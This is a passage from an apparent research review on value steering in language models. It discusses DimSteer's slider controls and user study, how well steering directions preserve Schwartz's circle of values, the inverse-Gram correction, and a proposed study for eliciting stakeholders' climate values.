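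Here, precision is the share of discovered controls that match something people asked for, and recall is the share of people's requests that have a matching control. Suppose the system finds the controls "formality" and "enthusiasm" for a team announcement, and people ask for the announcement to be more formal, more excited, shorter and more direct. Both controls match a request, so precision is 100 per cent, but only two of the four requests have a matching control, so recall is 50 per cent.

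Most of the controls were relevant, but more than half of what people asked for was missing. Recall was low partly because two controls can't cover many different requests. Precision may be overstated, because each prompt had about 12 requests and a control had to match only one of them. Vague names make a match easier. For example, one control in the later user study was called "tone", which could match many requests about style.

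Recall matters more than precision for a list of values. Each of the four climate dimensions would probably match some stakeholder's request, so precision would be high. But the list omits the liberty that the homeowner wants and the energy security that the minister wants, and these omissions would lower only recall.

### The user test

Mallavarapu and Gu then had 16 people revise drafts with DimSteer and with an ordinary chat interface that used the same model. Each person did five tasks in both, and wrote down what they wanted to change before seeing any sliders. In the DimSteer condition, they had to use the sliders instead of writing instructions for edits.

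All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered things they wanted to adjust (the median was 6.5 on a seven-point scale), but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One of them, who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, found a slider called "dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it."

This complicates the use of recall, because if people recognise wishes that they couldn't put into words beforehand, a list of their requests is also incomplete. The ratings have a weakness too, since people who have just spent several minutes using a slider may decide that they wanted it all along.

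Participants rated the labels as fairly accurate (median 5). They were less sure that a slider changed only what its label described (median 4.5, not significantly above the neutral midpoint of 4, p = 0.074). Some participants noticed side effects even though the sliders used principal components from the same analysis, which are always perpendicular. The inverse-Gram correction would change nothing here, because the components' Gram matrix is already the identity.

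People rated their success equally highly with the sliders and with prompting, and how well the text matched what they had in mind did not reliably differ (p = 0.48). With the sliders, the median effort rating was 2 instead of 6, and the average task took 3.2 minutes instead of 5.7. But when Mallavarapu and Gu asked which interface people would rather use for their own writing, eight chose the sliders and eight chose prompting. Those who preferred prompting valued the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted. Five people added a control of their own during the tasks.

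A smaller comparison with eight other people tested whether the discovery step was necessary. They saw only the names of two sets of controls, one from DimSteer and one that GPT-5.6 Luna had suggested for the same prompt. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but found individual controls from each source useful about equally often (81 per cent for DimSteer and 84 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna). DimSteer did better at producing controls that people found both useful and unexpected (29 per cent against 17 per cent). Asking a language model for a list is therefore a strong alternative that takes very little work, and Pan and colleagues could have compared their dimensions with such a list.

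All of this concerns style. For the four prompts that every participant used, the sliders had names such as "vividness", "formality", "urgency" and "directness", and none resembled a value such as social justice. Thirty answers to the question about nuclear energy might differ most in length or confidence, and the same method would then produce sliders for those. Nobody has reported trying it on policy questions. The way of testing, which starts from people's own requests, could still be applied to any list of dimensions.

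### When values should move together

Even with a complete and well-understood list of dimensions, steering may not give people what they want. Using the inverse-Gram correction means assuming that someone who asks for more social justice wants the emphasis on future ethics to stay the same, unless they also ask for future ethics.

Schwartz's theory gives a reason to doubt that one value can be increased without changing its neighbours. *Whose Values?* (2025), which measures how people express values on social media, quotes a description of his circle of values as a continuum of related motivations, like the colours on a colour wheel, rather than a set of separate ones. If that is right, asking for more of one value alone is a little like asking for a colour to be more orange without becoming any redder or yellower.

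In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering directions preserve this circle. They used 20 values, based on a later, more detailed version of Schwartz's list, and assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. They computed directions from 200 examples per value, using several methods. They then subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, to remove what the directions had in common, and compared the cosines between the resulting directions with those the theory predicts.

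The prediction places the values 18 degrees apart around the circle. Neighbours should have a cosine of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart 0, and opposites −1. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual cosines in Qwen3.5-9B, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| How the direction was obtained | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
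| Average difference, in sparse autoencoder features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Average difference (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Rotation towards the value (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Continuous path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Trained on preferences between answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Trained to make chosen answers likelier (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Approximated training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 |

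Directions computed from differences between activations steered the model towards the requested value about as well as directions optimised to change its output, but only the activation-based directions preserved part of the circle. Two methods can therefore perform equally well on the target value and have quite different effects on everything else.

The contrast directions for climate come from the same family of methods as CAA. But Pan and colleagues use instruction-tuned models, and Abootorabi and colleagues found that the correlation for CAA was about half as high in such models. The directions for the climate values may therefore reflect only a little of how those values relate to one another in people.

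The match with the theory did not depend on wording. The difference between the two families remained when the researchers paraphrased all the questions and answers, or drew a fresh sample. It also appeared when they replaced Schwartz's values with six moral foundations.

The researchers also tested behaviour by steering the model towards one value and measuring how often it chose the answer that expressed each of the other 19. With the methods that preserve the circle, scores for compatible values rose and scores for opposing values fell in relative terms, as the theory predicts. The changes are relative because the researchers first subtracted the average effect of each steering direction and the average improvement of each tested value. If steering towards universalism raised benevolence by 10 points and power by 2, power could count as a loss. Each value also had only about 20 test questions,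 so one changed answer moves a score by about 5 points.

Han and colleagues found a similar structure with a different method. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they took the part shared by the prompted and unprompted directions. Two principal components explained 72.5 per cent of the variation among these ten vectors, and the values formed groups that matched Schwartz's four broad categories. The unshared parts showed no such structure. This fits the researchers' view that the shared part represents the value's meaning and the rest has more to do with following instructions.

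### Overlap as error and overlap as meaning

Pan and colleagues anticipate the objection that some joint movement is desirable. They distinguish geometric leakage, in which steering one value also shifts another because their directions happen to overlap, from semantic correlation, in which the values are related and people may expect them to rise together. They argue that leakage is never desirable. Someone who wants two related values to rise can give both a positive weight, as in (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3).

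A preference vector can specify any combination of value movements. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, uncorrected steering towards social justice is the same as corrected steering with the preference vector (0.54, 0.77, 1, 0.87), which is the social justice row of the Gram matrix. The correction therefore still allows every combination, but it makes independent movement the default, so a person who wants other values to rise as well has to work out which ones and by how much.

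The distinction between leakage and meaning is harder to defend, because the Gram matrix does not separate the two. Social justice and future ethics have the most similar contrast directions in Llama-3.2-3B, and Pan and colleagues attribute this to the "thematic overlap" between environmental justice and the ethics of future generations. If they are right, some of what the correction removes as leakage is similarity in meaning.

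The method of Abootorabi and colleagues can roughly separate the two. It subtracts the average of the four climate directions from each one, which removes what they all share, probably including the effects of having any persona. If the four directions overlapped equally, every pair would then have a cosine of −0.33. In the published matrix for Llama-3.2-3B, five of the six cosines are negative, between −0.27 and −0.63. The cosine between social justice and future ethics is 0.25, so these two have something in common beyond what all four share.

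An operator could remove the average and keep this remaining similarity, which would be a milder correction than the inverse of G. Nobody has tested this, but the results for pairs give some reason to try it, because uncorrected steering did better than corrected steering when the request was for both social justice and future ethics.

Schwartz's circle also can't be used to determine which values people want to change together. It describes priorities that tend to go together across many people, and a particular person may be an exception. It also predicts that raising one value will lower its opposites, but the homeowner who wants more attention to liberty may be happy for an answer to keep discussing safety. Abootorabi and colleagues treat agreement with the human pattern as a sign of better steering, whereas Mittal and colleagues mention the same shifts between related values while presenting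 a method meant to isolate each value. Only the person asking can say whether a shift is an error, because that depends on what they expected.

### Getting the values from people

Researchers have developed several ways to obtain values from people, and each could replace part of the climate pipeline.

In 2021, Enrico Liscio and colleagues proposed Axies, a method for listing the values relevant to a particular context from what people have written about it. Annotators read opinions from the public, note the values they find, and then combine their notes into one list. Software chooses the order of the opinions so that annotators see varied views. Six annotators produced lists for two contexts, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy. Two policy experts and 72 crowdworkers evaluated the lists, and the researchers concluded that the values were specific to the context, consistent between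 annotators and understandable to ordinary readers.

This method addresses coverage and understanding before anyone computes a steering direction. It also starts from opinions, which usually show what people care about, whereas the StackExchange questions often don't. But it takes several people's time for each new context, and the list can still miss the concerns of anyone whose opinions weren't collected.

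Value profiles describe a person's priorities without using a fixed list of values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues published them in 2025. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model uses the description to predict the person's other ratings. The profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the original ratings and predicted people's other ratings better than demographic details did. Grouping people with similar profiles also explained their disagreements better than the most informative demographic grouping did.

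A profile could serve as the persona prompt for a contrast direction. The homeowner's profile would presumably include freedom from regulation, even if no researcher had thought to list it. People can also read and correct their own profile, which is difficult with a vector of four weights. An operator would get a better idea of who the stakeholders are from groups of similar profiles than from three imagined professions.

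A third possibility is to skip the description and compute a direction from each person's choices. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, would allow this. It contains conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models, with each person's ratings of the answers. For user u, a steering direction could be

d_u ∝ average of h̄(r) over answers u rated highly − average of h̄(r) over answers u rated poorly

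where h̄(r) is again the average activation over the tokens of answer r. Such a direction needs no list, no persona and no preference vector. But PRISM has only five or so conversations per person, so a direction with thousands of entries would be very noisy, and it would mix the person's values with a liking for longer or better-written answers. Pooling people with similar profiles would reduce the noise. The result would still have no name, so nobody could ask for a little less of it.

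### A study that would answer the three questions

A study of the climate dimensions should recruit people who disagree with each other, including environmental campaigners, energy economists, people whose jobs depend on coal or gas, and people who object to regulation. The same participants could take part in every stage.

To test coverage, researchers would ask participants to read unsteered answers to about ten climate questions and, before seeing any list of dimensions, write down what they want each answer to stress more. Two coders who did not design the dimensions would then match each request to a dimension or to "none". This gives precision and recall, which the researchers should report separately for each group of participants, because an average could hide that a list works for campaigners but fails for people who object to regulation. Participants would then see the list and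 mark any dimensions they want but hadn't thought of, since the DimSteer study suggests there would be many.

The coders should score several lists against the same requests: the four merged dimensions, the twelve candidates, a list suggested by a language model, and a list drawn from half of the participants' requests and tested on the other half. If the twelve candidates had much higher recall than the four merged dimensions, the problem would be the merging, but if both had low recall, the problem would be the starting list.

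To test whether participants understand the dimensions, the researchers would show them each dimension's name and description and ask them to sort short passages by dimension. Some passages would support equity, others public participation and others freedom from regulation. If hardly anyone put the passages on freedom from regulation under social justice, liberty would not belong in that dimension, however often the two came up in the same questions. Participants would also predict which of two answers came from raising a dimension, and the researchers would compare these predictions with the judge model's verdicts.

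To test satisfaction, participants would set their own weights and then compare answers without knowing how the model had produced them. The comparison needs at least five versions:

1. The unsteered answer.
2. An answer from uncorrected steering with the participant's weights.
3. An answer from corrected steering with the same weights.
4. An answer to a prompt in which the participant describes the request in their own words.
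5. An answer from corrected steering with the weights of a participant from another group.

The last version matters most. If people liked answers steered by a stranger's weights as much as those steered by their own, steering might be making answers more appealing in general, but it wouldn't be tailoring them to each person.

Participants would say which answer they would rather have received, whether it did what they had asked, and whether it had lost anything they wanted to keep. They would also say whether they welcomed changes in values they hadn't asked to change. Their judgments would show when it is an error for two values to move together, and researchers could use them to set the strength of the correction for each pair.

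People may not know what a weight of 0.7 means, so the study should also infer weights from their choices. If e_Ak is the emphasis that answer A places on dimension k, a standard model of the probability that someone prefers A to B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ w_k (e_Ak − e_Bk)))

Fitting this model to a person's choices gives the weights w that best explain them. If the fitted weights differed a lot from the stated ones, or if no weights predicted the choices well, the preference vector would poorly represent what that person wants.

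A study of people's preferences would need a manageable number of participants. Corrected steering won about 57 per cent of comparisons on the requested value in the main climate experiment. If people preferred the steered answers at the same rate, a study would need about 400 independent comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference. Judgments from the same person aren't independent, so a few hundred participants making several comparisons each would be safer. Separate results for each group would require more participants.
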